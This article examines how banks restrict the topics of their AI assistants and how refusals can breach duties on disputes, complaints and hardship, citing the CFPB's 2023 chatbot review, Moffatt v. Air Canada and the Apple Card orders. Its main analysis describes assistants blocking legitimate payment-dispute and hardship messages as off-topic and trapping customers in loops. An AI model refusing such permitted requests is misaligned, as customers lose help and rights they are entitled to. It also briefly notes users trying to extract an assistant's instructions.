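# Topic restriction in banks' AI assistants and the duties of consumer protection

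## What bank assistants are, and why banks restrict their topics

A bank assistant is a chat or voice program that customers use to ask their bank questions and, in some cases, to move money. Banks offer them on their websites and in their mobile apps, where they take over part of the work of branches and call centres. Older programs choose from replies that staff wrote in advance. In the early 2020s, banks began to introduce programs built on large language models, which write a new reply each time. "Chatbot" covers both kinds, though "assistant" fits the newer programs best.

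Banks rarely let an assistant discuss everything its underlying model could. They set a scope, the subjects and tasks the assistant may handle, and make it decline the rest. This practice, called topic restriction, serves partly to keep the bank within the law. But the law also requires banks to act on certain customer messages, such as a report of a wrong payment, and an assistant designed to decline messages outside its scope may decline those too.

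### From fixed menus to language models

*Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), published by a US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes rule-based chatbots as programs that follow a decision tree or look for keywords and return one of a limited set of preset responses. For example, the customer picks "make a payment" from a menu, or types a sentence and the program finds the word "payment" in it. Developers call each purpose the program can recognise an "intent". When a message matches no intent, the program typically apologises or shows the menu again.

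Such a chatbot needs no separate topical guardrail (the component that enforces topic restriction), because its list of intents already limits what it can discuss. It can't discuss an election, for example, because nobody has written it a reply about elections. However, it also fails on banking questions whose wording the developers did not foresee. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the assistant at the Malaysian digital bank Ryt Bank, contrasts keyword systems, which react to "pay" or "transfer" in any context, with a language model that interprets "pay people I owe" as a request to send money.

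A language model predicts what text should follow, based on patterns in very large datasets. Those datasets cover far more than banking, so a model that can explain an overdraft fee can also recommend a share or write a school essay. It will try to respond to almost any request unless the bank adds something to restrict it.

Some programs fall between the two types. Capital One trained its chatbot Eno, launched in 2017, on real customer conversations, but the tasks the CFPB lists for it are familiar ones, such as checking a balance or locking a card. For topic restriction, the important difference is whether a model writes the reply. If the model only interprets the customer's message and the program then returns an approved text, the customer may get the wrong text but never an unapproved one. A model that writes the reply itself can produce text the bank has not approved.

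The CFPB also uses the term "domain-specific chatbot" for a program confined to one field, such as health care or banking. The term describes the program's purpose but doesn't specify how developers keep the program within that field.

### How widely banks use assistants

According to the CFPB, all ten of the largest US commercial banks had chatbots by 2023, though much of the industry still relied on simple rule-based ones. More recent surveys show how widely AI is used in customer service, but they cover more than customer-facing assistants built on language models.

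The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reported that 55% of surveyed EU banks used general-purpose AI or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) in consumer-facing processes. The most common uses included digital assistants for customers, but also fraud alerts and tools that help call-centre staff, which a customer may never see, so the share of surveyed banks with an assistant as defined here is probably well below 55%.

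The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that about 27% of the financial firms it surveyed worldwide had fully deployed AI in customer support, and another 46% were piloting or developing it. 67% of traditional institutions had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with 82% of fintechs (younger technology-based firms). Small banks may be further behind. American Banker's *Banks, credit unions turn to AI for customer service boost* described most leaders of community banks and credit unions as still exploring AI or running small pilots.

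British figures are newer but even broader. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, puts adoption of AI of any sort at 86%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, relays a Financial Times report that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms responded, and the figures are self-reported.

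By these numbers, AI is common in customer support, and much of it is unfinished. Many institutions are still deciding what their assistants may talk about.

### Where a restriction can sit

A bank can restrict topics at several points between the customer's message and the reply. The simplest is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The bank can use it to list permitted subjects and tell the model to decline others, but this works only if the model follows the instructions.

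A separate check can examine the customer's message before it reaches the assistant's main model, and stop it if it appears off-topic. Routing by intent goes further and assigns each message to one of a few categories, such as payments or general questions, each handled by its own component. A message that fits no category gets a refusal or a stock reply. A check on the reply examines the model's draft before the customer sees it, and can catch an investment recommendation given in answer to a harmless question.

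The remaining place to apply restrictions is the assistant's tools, the functions it uses to look up or change data in the bank's systems. An assistant with no tool for buying shares cannot buy any, whatever it writes about them.

Banks can combine these measures in the harness, the code around the model, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and who checks its actions. At Ryt Bank, according to Chua and colleagues, a message passes through a guardrail and then an intent classifier before reaching the component that acts on it, and the customer must confirm any payment.

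The order of the checks affects the customer. An early check takes little computing and keeps hostile text away from the rest of the system, but a message it blocks never reaches the later components, including the one that would have recognised a payment dispute. A check on the reply runs late enough for the system to have registered the dispute, if it was designed to. Permission to discuss disputes achieves little if the assistant has no tool for opening one, because the customer gets an explanation but the bank does not open a case.

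### Why banks restrict topics

The clearest legal reason for banks to restrict topics is the regulation of financial advice. Many countries allow only authorised firms or people to make personal investment recommendations, and a language model will readily produce one, such as which fund a customer should buy.

A second worry is hallucination, the term for fluent but untrue text that language models sometimes produce. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of financial firms named hallucination and unreliable output as a risk, and the EBA lists reputational damage and litigation among the possible results. A narrow scope helps because a bank can check answers about its own fees against its own documents, but has no such reference for tax law or medicine. However, a topical guardrail does not stop an assistant from stating the wrong overdraft fee, because that answer is on-topic.

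Even a true reply can harm a bank's reputation. The assistant's replies appear under the bank's name, so a remark about a political party or a competitor can embarrass the bank. Ryt Bank's guardrail has a category for politically sensitive content.

Banks also restrict topics to limit misuse, since some users try to extract the assistant's instructions or talk it out of its rules. The consultancy KPMG (2026) found in its first-quarter banking survey that leaders regarded misuse by bad actors, along with data security, privacy and regulatory risk, as the main constraint on expanding AI. They planned to tighten guardrails over the following six to twelve months, particularly for high-risk and customer-facing uses. Topic restriction only partly addresses misuse, because a fraudster's request to change the phone number on an account is also on-topic.

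Banks restrict topics partly to save money. They pay for the computing power behind each reply from a language model, so they have little reason to offer free help with homework. Staff time costs them more. The CFPB observed that banks introduced chatbots largely to reduce the cost of human agents, and cited a saving of about $0.70 per interaction, a figure that goes back to a 2017 forecast by the firm Juniper Research. The saving shrinks when a conversation reaches a member of staff, so a bank has a financial motive to let a refusal end the conversation, even when the customer needs escalation, i.e. the transfer of the conversation and its record to someone who can act on it.

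### The duties that a conversation can engage

The details differ by country, but four kinds of duty recur in the law and in regulators' expectations. Banks must give customers accurate information that does not mislead them, for instance about charges and rights. They must deal with complaints and disputes, which generally means recording, investigating and replying to them, often by a deadline. They must give customers workable access to help, which in some places includes a right to reach a person. They must also take care of customers in difficulty, for instance by discussing options with someone who cannot meet a payment.

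A bank still has these duties when software handles the conversation. The CFPB said in 2023 that chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer finance laws as the processes they replace, and that firms may be liable when they do not. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators and 18% of financial firms placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution. This disagreement matters because banks often buy AI from outside. In the British survey, according to 凤凰网, third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of such systems. A bank that buys its AI may therefore be responsible for a guardrail that it understands mainly from the vendor's description.

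A duty-triggering message is one that obliges the bank to act. These messages include complaints, payment disputes, fraud reports, statements of financial difficulty, and requests to speak to a person where the law grants that right. Most of the banks' reasons for restricting topics concern what the assistant might say, and refusing to answer is the safe response to those risks. With a duty-triggering message, the risk is that the bank will fail to act, and a refusal may itself breach the bank's duty.

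### One message, four parts

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's assistant, "You've charged me twice, I've got no money until Friday, and I want to know if your chief executive's bonus is to blame." People who are short of money and annoyed write like this.

The first part is a dispute. A shop may have taken a card payment twice, or the bank may have charged a fee twice. Different rules may govern the two, so somebody has to find out which happened. The second part is a statement of hardship. It makes the dispute urgent, since a refund next week would come too late to buy food on Thursday. The hardship may also call for separate help, such as a short-term arrangement or a stop on further charges.

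It is harder to tell whether the customer is also complaining. The customer never uses the word "complaint", and someone who only wants the second charge reversed may not think of the request as one, but the tone suggests that it is. A careful member of staff would either log a complaint or ask the customer.

The remaining part of the message, about the chief executive's bonus, is outside any scope a bank is likely to choose. The assistant cannot know whether executive pay had anything to do with the charge, and a bank would not want it to speculate. But the remark is also the strongest sign in the message that the customer is dissatisfied with the bank. A guardrail that removed the off-topic words and passed on the rest would therefore delete the best reason for treating the message as a complaint.

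If the guardrail gives the message a single label and that label is off-topic, the customer, who has no money until Friday, gets a polite reply that the assistant can help only with banking. The bank registers neither the dispute nor the hardship. This is a false block, a legitimate message that the guardrail stops as off-topic.

A sensible designer would prefer to mark the message on-topic, since most of it is about banking. That is the better mistake, and a capable model that received the full text might handle all of it well, but the label doesn't guarantee that. If the system then routes messages by intent, it may choose one purpose and drop the others; in the examples that Chua and colleagues print, each message receives exactly one intent. The question about the bonus also goes through with everything else, and the model may invent an explanation of the bank's pay policy, which is the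 kind of statement the restriction was meant to prevent.

A more accurate off-topic classifier would not remove this difficulty, because developers measure accuracy against a correct label, and neither label is correct for this message. The bank needs to decide on each part separately: open the dispute, respond to the lack of money, record the complaint or ask about it, and decline the bonus question in a sentence while leaving the customer's words in the record for whoever takes over the case.

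## The US consumer bureau's 2023 review of bank chatbots

The message about the double charge is hypothetical, but American customers had been describing similar trouble to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for several years. The bureau collects public complaints about banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit reporting companies. In June 2023 it published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, which draws on those complaints and looks at the chatbots of the ten largest US commercial banks.

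The review bases its description of the banks largely on press releases, help pages and news coverage, which show what some of the banks promised. U.S. Bank, for example, advertised that its Smart Assistant could dispute transactions as well as transfer money. The bureau does not describe any tests of chatbots by its own staff, so the evidence that chatbots fail customers comes mainly from the complaints.

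### What the complaints can show

The CFPB quoted eight complaints, with the companies' names removed. One dates from 2020, six from 2022 and one from January 2023. Customers wrote seven of the eight before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most of them had probably used a rule-based program. At least two complaints appear to concern companies other than banks, one a debt collector and the other a credit reporting firm.

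Nobody can tell from the complaints how often chatbots fail, how the banks compare, or whether a chatbot does worse than a telephone line. The bureau cited an industry estimate that more than 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022, but it did not publish how many complaints mentioned a chatbot, and customers who got what they needed had no reason to complain. The bureau observed that such complaints were increasing, but that could reflect wider use. Each complaint is also only the customer's account, which the bureau had not verified.

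Complaints are more useful for identifying kinds of failure, including some that a bank's own statistics may hide. If a customer gives up and closes the chat, the bank may count the conversation as one that didn't need staff. A complaint records what the customer wanted and where the attempt failed, which is often enough to work out the likely cause.

### How the chatbots failed

The bureau's first concern was how chatbots handle disputes. A chatbot may recognise a dispute only when the customer uses particular wording, and the CFPB made the same criticism of human staff who must follow a tight script. Customers with limited English are especially likely to miss the expected phrase. Even a chatbot that recognises the dispute may be unable to investigate it. If it can only repeat the bank's records, it cannot help a customer who believes those records are wrong.

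The bureau's example here, a complaint from January 2023, illustrates the later stage of the process. A chat service told the customer that it would open a dispute and that a provisional credit would arrive within 48 hours. Neither happened. A second chat agent confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute, promised again to open one, and could not supply a case number. After another 48 hours, the customer was on a third agent. The word "agent" could refer to a program or a person. Either way, the chat service had recognized the request, but the bank still had no case on file.

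The CFPB had better evidence of insufficient answers than of wrong ones. A customer complained in January 2022 that an app had sent them to a page of frequently asked questions, which did not cover their situation, and then to a chatbot that repeated the answers from that page. The app also offered email, but the customer needed a quicker reply. None of the eight complaints clearly describes a chatbot misstating a fee or a rule. For false answers, the CFPB relied on studies of general-purpose programs, including ChatGPT, Meta's BlenderBot and Google's LaMDA. Those models are several generations old, so the studies are a poor guide to how often a current assistant errs.

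The bureau used the term "doom loops" for conversations that repeat the same unhelpful replies and offer no way to reach a person. In June 2020, one person complained about a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The phone system kept asking for account details and the online chat kept telling them to log in, but they could do neither because they had no account with the company.

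The review also found that a company can block customers' access to staff by offering none or by making people wait unreasonably long. In October 2022, a customer who was trying to refinance a mortgage complained that the lender could not obtain their credit report because it was frozen. The credit reporting company's website and chatbot both indicated that the report was not frozen. The customer and the mortgage company called for two weeks without reaching anyone who could explain the contradiction. Another automated answer would not have helped, because the customer was questioning the record that the chatbot was reading.

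The bureau also cited a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed help from a person afterwards. That figure comes from a Forbes article about customer service during the holidays, so it is not a rate for bank chatbots.

Some chatbots did not work. In February 2022 a customer complained of a chat window that stayed on the typing screen and accepted no text, while the company's telephone numbers led only to automated systems. Another wrote in April 2022 that a bank's chatbot did not display properly in any browser, and that the version in the mobile app kept asking which account the question was about. The CFPB also warned of security risks, such as fake chatbots that fraudsters use to imitate a company and chat logs that expose personal data. These problems have little to do with topic restriction.

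### Loops and limited scope

The report's most important point for topic restriction is that loops are often caused "when a customer's issue falls outside the chatbot's limited capabilities". The debt complaint fits this closely. The chat was designed for account holders and could not handle a debt dispute from someone without an account, so it could only repeat the reply that had already failed.

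"Capabilities" is a wider term than scope. A rule-based chatbot has only its prewritten replies, but an assistant built on a language model could often discuss an unusual problem sensibly, and may decline because the bank has restricted its topics. The limit is then the bank's choice, but the customer still has an issue that the program will not address, and rephrasing it produces the same refusal. A bank that replaces an old chatbot with a capable model and adds a strict topic restriction can therefore recreate the loop that the better model might have removed.

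Limited scope does not explain every loop, and the bureau gave no count to support its claim that it often does. In July 2022 a credit card customer complained that a virtual assistant had sent them in circles on the day their payment was due, and that they now expected a late fee. Paying a bill is among the most common tasks that banks advertise for their chatbots, so the subject was presumably within the program's scope, but the program still failed.

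The CFPB also suggested that some companies might prefer automation because software is less likely than staff to waive a fee or negotiate. It cited a news article on software that sets apartment rents, which is weak evidence about banks. The incentive is still plausible, and an assistant whose scope excludes fee waivers would make waivers less likely whether or not anybody intended it.

### The legal claim

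According to the CFPB, a bank that uses a chatbot risks breaking federal law if the program gives inaccurate information, fails to recognise that a customer is invoking a federal right, or fails to protect the customer's data. The second risk is the most relevant to topic restriction, because customers rarely cite a statute. Someone who writes "I never bought this" may be exercising rights under the federal rules on disputes without knowing those rules exist, and an assistant that classes the message as off-topic has failed to recognise this.

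The report created no new duty. The CFPB stated in a note that it did not intend the document to impose obligations, define rights or interpret any law, and that liability would depend on the facts. In the press release, it advised banks to avoid making a chatbot their main service channel when it was reasonably clear that the chatbot could not meet customers' needs. In a blog post on the report, the CFPB named a more definite legal basis, the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. It had already found that inaccurate answers from human representatives could breach that ban, and had found violations where companies failed to resolve customers' problems with accessing their money or making payments.

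Four months later, the CFPB's *Consumer Information Requests to Large Banks and Credit Unions* (2023) offered a legal interpretation of section 1034(c) of the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which applies to banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets. The section requires these institutions to comply in a timely manner with customers' requests for information about their own accounts. Customers do not have to mention the section. In the bureau's view, a bank could breach it by forcing customers to use a chatbot that does not understand their requests or answer them adequately, and would breach it by misstating the amount of a monthly fee.

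The opinion also gives some idea of what a bank may safely leave out of its assistant's scope. The CFPB read the section as giving customers a right to information about balances, transactions, interest rates, fees and the account agreement, but not about the bank's internal procedures, financial performance or marketing strategy. Banks could also choose the channel through which they answered. On this reading, an assistant may decline an account question if it sends the customer to another channel that works, but a refusal that leaves the customer with no way to get an answer could count as an unreasonable obstacle.

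In a January 2024 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated an earlier request that the bureau rescind the opinion or clarify parts of it, ideally through a formal rulemaking with public comment. The section the opinion interprets had been in force since 2011, but Financial Services Perspectives (2024) noted that the bureau had still not brought an enforcement action or issued a supervisory finding under it.

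### Why a narrow scope does not make answers accurate

A Canadian airline case shows the limits of narrowing a bank assistant's scope to prevent wrong answers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after a grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

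The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there, and that the company was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, rejected both arguments. He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, that the company is responsible for everything on the site, and that customers have no reason to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

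Bereavement fares are within the scope of an airline's chatbot, so even a perfect topical guardrail would have allowed both the question and the wrong answer. To catch the error, Air Canada would have had to compare the answer with its correct policy text, which was one click away. A narrow scope makes such a comparison easier, but somebody still has to build the check.

The airline could instead have forbidden the chatbot to discuss bereavement fares. That would have prevented the false statement, but the chatbot would have told a grieving customer nothing about the fares. Such a restriction is less attractive for a bank than it looks, because customers have the strongest claim to an answer on the subjects where a wrong answer does the most damage, such as fees and payment dates. Under the bureau's reading of section 1034(c), a large bank could be at fault either for giving the wrong figure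 or for refusing to answer.

The decision has limited authority because it came from a small claims tribunal applying Canadian law on negligent misrepresentation, and it does not bind American courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models specifically. The point about scope doesn't depend on the technology, since a reply an employee wrote in advance can be just as wrong.

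### The industry's reply

Banks answered the 2023 report with customer satisfaction figures. FOX Business cited an American Bankers Association survey from October 2022, in which 95% of Americans with a bank account rated their bank's customer service as good, very good or excellent. Nine in ten were satisfied or very satisfied with their main bank. Brooke Ybarra, a senior vice president of the association, described chatbots as an additional channel and said customers could still talk to a representative.

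The survey asked about banks' service in general. Many respondents may never have used a chatbot, or may have used one only to look up a balance. Overall satisfaction can also be high while a minority has a serious problem. If 1% of the 98 million people who used a bank's chatbot in 2022 had failed to get a dispute or an urgent request through, 980,000 people would have been affected, and the survey result could have been the same. The 1% is hypothetical, since neither side has published a real figure.

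The survey suggests that chatbots had not ruined banking for most Americans, and the complaints cannot show otherwise. The complaints are better evidence on whether particular designs trap people with unusual or urgent problems. The most useful figure would be how often banks open a dispute after a customer raises one in chat, which they could calculate from their own records. More recent reporting is less favorable to the industry than the 2022 survey. *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?* (Crosman, 2026) described a lack of trust that experts thought banks still had to overcome.

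John Berlau of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a different objection, telling FOX Business that Congress had given the bureau no authority over AI and that customers who disliked a bank's automated service could go elsewhere. He also thought that a firm that deceives customers through AI should face the same penalties as one that deceives them through employees. Berlau and the bureau therefore largely agreed about false answers but differed on whether poor access to help is a matter for regulators.

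The CFPB had anticipated the argument about choice. Borrowers do not choose the company that services their mortgage, and nobody chooses a credit reporting company. Even people who can choose usually learn how a bank handles problems only after opening an account, when leaving is a nuisance. This is a good reply for disputes and fraud, which few people think about when comparing banks, but it is weaker for everyday service, where a customer can judge the chatbot in the first week.

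### The report's standing today

In August 2024 the White House announced that the CFPB would go further by proposing a rule requiring companies to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Venable's *CFPB to Tackle Customer Service, Chatbots* (2024) reported that the bureau also planned rules or guidance on when using a chatbot is unlawful, including when customers believe they are talking to a human. The bureau's leadership changed in early 2025. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which covers the period to December 2025, lists small business lending, access to personal financial data and equal credit opportunity as the current priorities for rules, but not chatbots. Other jurisdictions, notably California and the European Union, have since adopted laws on customers' access to a person.

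On May 12, 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents: eight policy statements, seven interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 other items. *Chatbots in consumer finance* is not on the bureau's list of withdrawn documents. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, does not include it among either the withdrawn or the active documents. This is as expected, because it is a research report and was not presented as guidance. The press release and the blog post are now labeled as archived and possibly outdated, while the report itself is on the bureau's website without that label.

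The bureau withdrew the opinion on section 1034(c), which contained the clearest federal statement that a bad chatbot can break a specific law. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) explains that the withdrawals are not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing which documents to keep. According to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the notice does not dispute the content of any of the withdrawn documents. The bureau's stated reason was a general policy of avoiding guidance.

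Section 1034(c) still requires large banks to answer requests for account information, even though the opinion interpreting it was withdrawn. The ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices also still applies, as do the federal rules on disputes and the deadlines that mortgage servicers must meet when borrowers ask for information. Banks can now argue more freely about what section 1034(c) requires of a chatbot.

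Federal enforcement has weakened much more than the law has. The CFPB states in its semi-annual report that it closed 76% of its supervisory actions, scaled down its examinations, and dropped nearly twenty cases brought under its previous leadership. State officials can also enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Act, so a bank's exposure depends partly on where its customers live.

The newer complaint data do not show how often chatbots fail, and the doubling of complaints in 2025 is not evidence that chatbots got worse. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, a newsletter item for business lenders, cites the bureau's figure that 88% of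 the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting. Another 387,400 were about debt collection. The remaining 400,000 or so covered bank accounts, cards, mortgages and everything else, with no separate figure for chatbots.

Outsiders can no longer study new complaints as the 2023 report did. On August 14, 2026 the bureau stopped publishing the narratives, which are customers' own accounts of what happened. It considered them unverified and misleading, and Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026) quotes it as calling them a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". That is a fair objection to using narratives to estimate a failure rate, but they also helped reporters at the news organisation ProPublica investigate several financial companies, as Jacobs (2026) recalls in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers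 Just Made Another Business-Friendly*. The bureau still publishes coded fields such as the company, the product, the issue and whether the company responded on time. A complaint about being stuck in a chatbot's loop over a card payment would probably appear there as a card complaint, with no mention of the chatbot.

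## Apple Card: disputes that never reached the bank

Complaints describe a failure as the customer saw it. The best American example of the company's side is Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. Customers could dispute a purchase by messaging from an iPhone. Tens of thousands of those disputes never reached Goldman, which was responsible for investigating them. In October 2024 the CFPB issued orders against both companies.

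The software consisted of forms, a prewritten message and a link, so no language model was at fault. The case matters for assistants because a conversational interface received messages with legal force and the process behind it failed to forward them to the bank. A bank could make the same mistake even with a far more capable program handling the conversation.

### How the disputes went missing

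Under a 2017 contract, Apple designed the screens that customers used, while Goldman lent the money and investigated disputes. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple, a customer began a dispute by selecting a transaction in the iPhone's Wallet app, tapping "Report an Issue" and choosing the type of problem on a short form. The phone then opened the Messages app with a message already written. Once the customer pressed send, the dispute should have gone to Goldman.

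On June 25, 2020, Apple began sending customers with some types of problem a link to a second form, under the words "Ok. We'll need a little more information about this transaction." If the customer did not complete that form, Apple did not send the dispute to Goldman, and neither company investigated it or contacted the customer again. This went on until at least July 31, 2021. The bureau gave the number of unsent disputes only as "tens of thousands".

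Many of the people who stopped there probably assumed that the bank had their case, since they had picked the transaction, named the problem and sent a message, and the reply began with "Ok". The CFPB concluded that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because neither company had made clear that an unfinished form meant no investigation. Some customers waited a long time for their money. Goldman also reported some of them to credit reporting companies over amounts that nobody had reviewed. The bureau saw no benefit to consumers or competition that could outweigh the harm, and found Apple's conduct unfair under federal law.

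Apple's error was to make the second form a condition of sending the dispute to the bank. It could have forwarded the first message immediately and added the details if they came. The bureau did not object to the form itself, and an investigator may well need more information than the first message contained.

The card's customer agreement gave a postal address for disputes and added, "You may also contact us using Messages." Monthly statements carried the same information until at least July 2021. The bureau found that a dispute sent through Messages could therefore qualify as a billing error notice, the written notice that starts a card issuer's legal deadlines.

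The bureau had warned in its 2023 review about chatbots that fail to recognise a dispute. Apple's system did not have to recognise one, because the customer had already tapped "Report an Issue". A bank that checks only how well its assistant identifies disputes would miss this kind of failure.

### Findings, penalties and what remains of the orders

Goldman also mishandled many of the disputes that did reach it. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against the bank, its systems, procedures and staff caused widespread errors between August 2019 and at least December 2021. Goldman sent late, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgements and about 145,000 letters explaining the outcome. It held customers liable in tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorised use without first investigating properly.

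Four days before the launch, a presentation to Goldman's board described the disputes system as "not fully ready". The contract allowed Apple to seek $25 million for every 90 days of delay that Goldman caused. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* gives this as the reason the bank went ahead.

Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty. Goldman had to pay $45 million and set aside at least $19.8 million for customers. These sums also cover misleading marketing of an interest-free instalment plan, so they do not show what the lost disputes alone would have cost. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no court has tested them.

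The orders' instructions are more useful to a bank designing an assistant. Apple had to forward every dispute that came through Messages, whether or not it met the legal definition of a notice, and run tests before making a material change to how it handled disputes. Goldman must credit the whole disputed amount, plus related charges, whenever it misses the 30-day deadline for acknowledging a billing error notice. Losing a notice therefore costs Goldman at least as much as deciding the dispute in the customer's favour.

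The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended Apple's order on September 22, 2025, about four years early, and waived any alleged non-compliance. Apple had already paid the penalty. The bureau gave no reason for the termination and did not retract its findings. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025) described the decision as part of a series of early terminations.

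The CFPB's order against Goldman appears to be still in force. In July 2026 the docket on the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* page listed no termination or modification, and the order runs until at least October 2029. If Goldman sells the card business, the buyer must agree in writing to comply with the order, but the requirement to give an automatic credit for a missed acknowledgement applies only to Goldman.

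### The double charge as a debit card payment

The hypothetical customer who wrote "You've charged me twice, I've got no money until Friday" has different rights depending on the card. For a debit card, Regulation E applies, which covers electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* contains the regulation's provision on errors and the official commentary.

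The customer must assert an error of a kind the regulation lists, such as an unauthorised transfer, an incorrect transfer or a bookkeeping mistake by the bank that relates to a transfer. If a shop took one payment twice, the second is at least an incorrect transfer.

Notice can be oral or written, and it must reach the bank within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the error. It must let the bank identify the customer and the account, and indicate why the customer believes there is an error. The customer has to give the type, date and amount of the error only as far as possible. A customer writing in a banking app has already logged in, so the bank knows who they are, and the message gives the reason. The missing date and amount should not matter, since the bank can look for two matching payments in its own records.

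The bank's deadlines run from the day it receives the notice. Suppose the message arrives on Monday, June 1, 2026, at a bank whose business days are Monday to Friday:

- By June 15, ten business days later, the bank must decide whether there was an error. It then has one business day to correct an error and three to report the result.
- If it needs longer, it must return the disputed amount to the account by June 15 and let the customer spend it during the investigation. This is called provisional credit.
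- With provisional credit in place, the bank normally has 45 days from the notice to finish. For a debit card payment at a shop's terminal it has 90 days, in this case until August 30.

A bank may ask for written confirmation of an oral notice. If none arrives within ten business days, the bank need not give provisional credit, but it can't delay the investigation while it waits. A chat message is already in writing, so this exception should matter mainly for voice assistants. But the bank must tell the customer about the requirement, and where to send the confirmation, when the customer first reports the error, and a voice assistant that declines to discuss the subject will not have done so.

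It is less clear whether a customer can give notice through any channel. The CFPB commentary allows a bank to require notice at one telephone number or address that it has disclosed, provided it has "reasonable procedures" for referring customers who try another way. The commentary does not define "reasonable procedures", but an assistant that gives the right number and explains that the customer must report the error there would probably meet this requirement. If the assistant refused without mentioning disputes, the bank probably would not meet it, and would then struggle to argue that the chat message did not count as notice.

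Whether a customer triggers the procedure can also depend on wording. Asking for information to find out whether there was an error triggers it, but merely asking whether a payment has left the account, without asserting an error, does not. "Did you charge me twice?" could be read either way. The hypothetical customer is blunt enough to avoid this ambiguity, but many people are less direct.

If the bank charged a monthly account fee twice, the mistake may not relate to an electronic transfer, so the procedure may not apply.

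Regulation E allows the bank until June 15 to provide the money, so the customer is not guaranteed any by Friday. The bank can act sooner, and the commentary allows it to correct the account without investigating, which staff might reasonably do for a small and obvious duplicate.

### The double charge as a credit card payment

Regulation Z covers credit card billing errors, and the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* sets out the procedure. The card issuer must receive written notice at the address it has disclosed for this purpose within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the error. The notice must contain much the same information as one for a debit card.

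A chat message satisfies the requirement if the issuer's billing rights statement, the document that explains how to dispute a charge, accepts electronic notices and says how to send them. Apple Card's statement did both. If the statement gives only a postal address, the double-charge message is probably not a valid notice, however clear it is. The same chat message can therefore start the deadlines at one bank and not at another, depending on a document that few customers read. The commentary does not address a bank that advertises its assistant as a way to dispute charges but gives only a postal address in its statement.

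The regulation also does not name duplicate charges among its billing errors. A duplicate made by the bank could count as an accounting error, and one made by a shop could count as unauthorised credit or as a charge for goods that never arrived. The list includes requests for clarification about a charge, so most complaints about duplicate charges should fit at least one category.

Timing is more awkward because the regulation defines these errors by reference to a periodic statement, and a customer who spots the second charge in the app that evening may write before any statement shows it. The rule sets a deadline for giving notice but no earliest date. A cautious bank would accept the early message, because rejecting it would require the customer to watch for the statement and complain again.

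If the June 1 message is a valid notice, the issuer must acknowledge it in writing by July 1, unless it has resolved the dispute by then. It must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles and no more than 90 days, which means by August 30 at the latest. An issuer that fails to follow the procedure generally has to credit the disputed amount.

Regulation Z lets the customer withhold the disputed amount and related charges while the issuer investigates, though it does not require provisional credit. During that time, the issuer may not try to collect these amounts or report them as overdue. If the customer pays the card by automatic debit from a bank account, the issuer must leave the disputed amount out of the next payment, provided the notice arrives at least three business days beforehand. For someone with no money until Friday, this could help more than a credit two weeks later.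 But if the bank does not register the notice, the automatic payment goes ahead in full.

### Cash App's automatic replies

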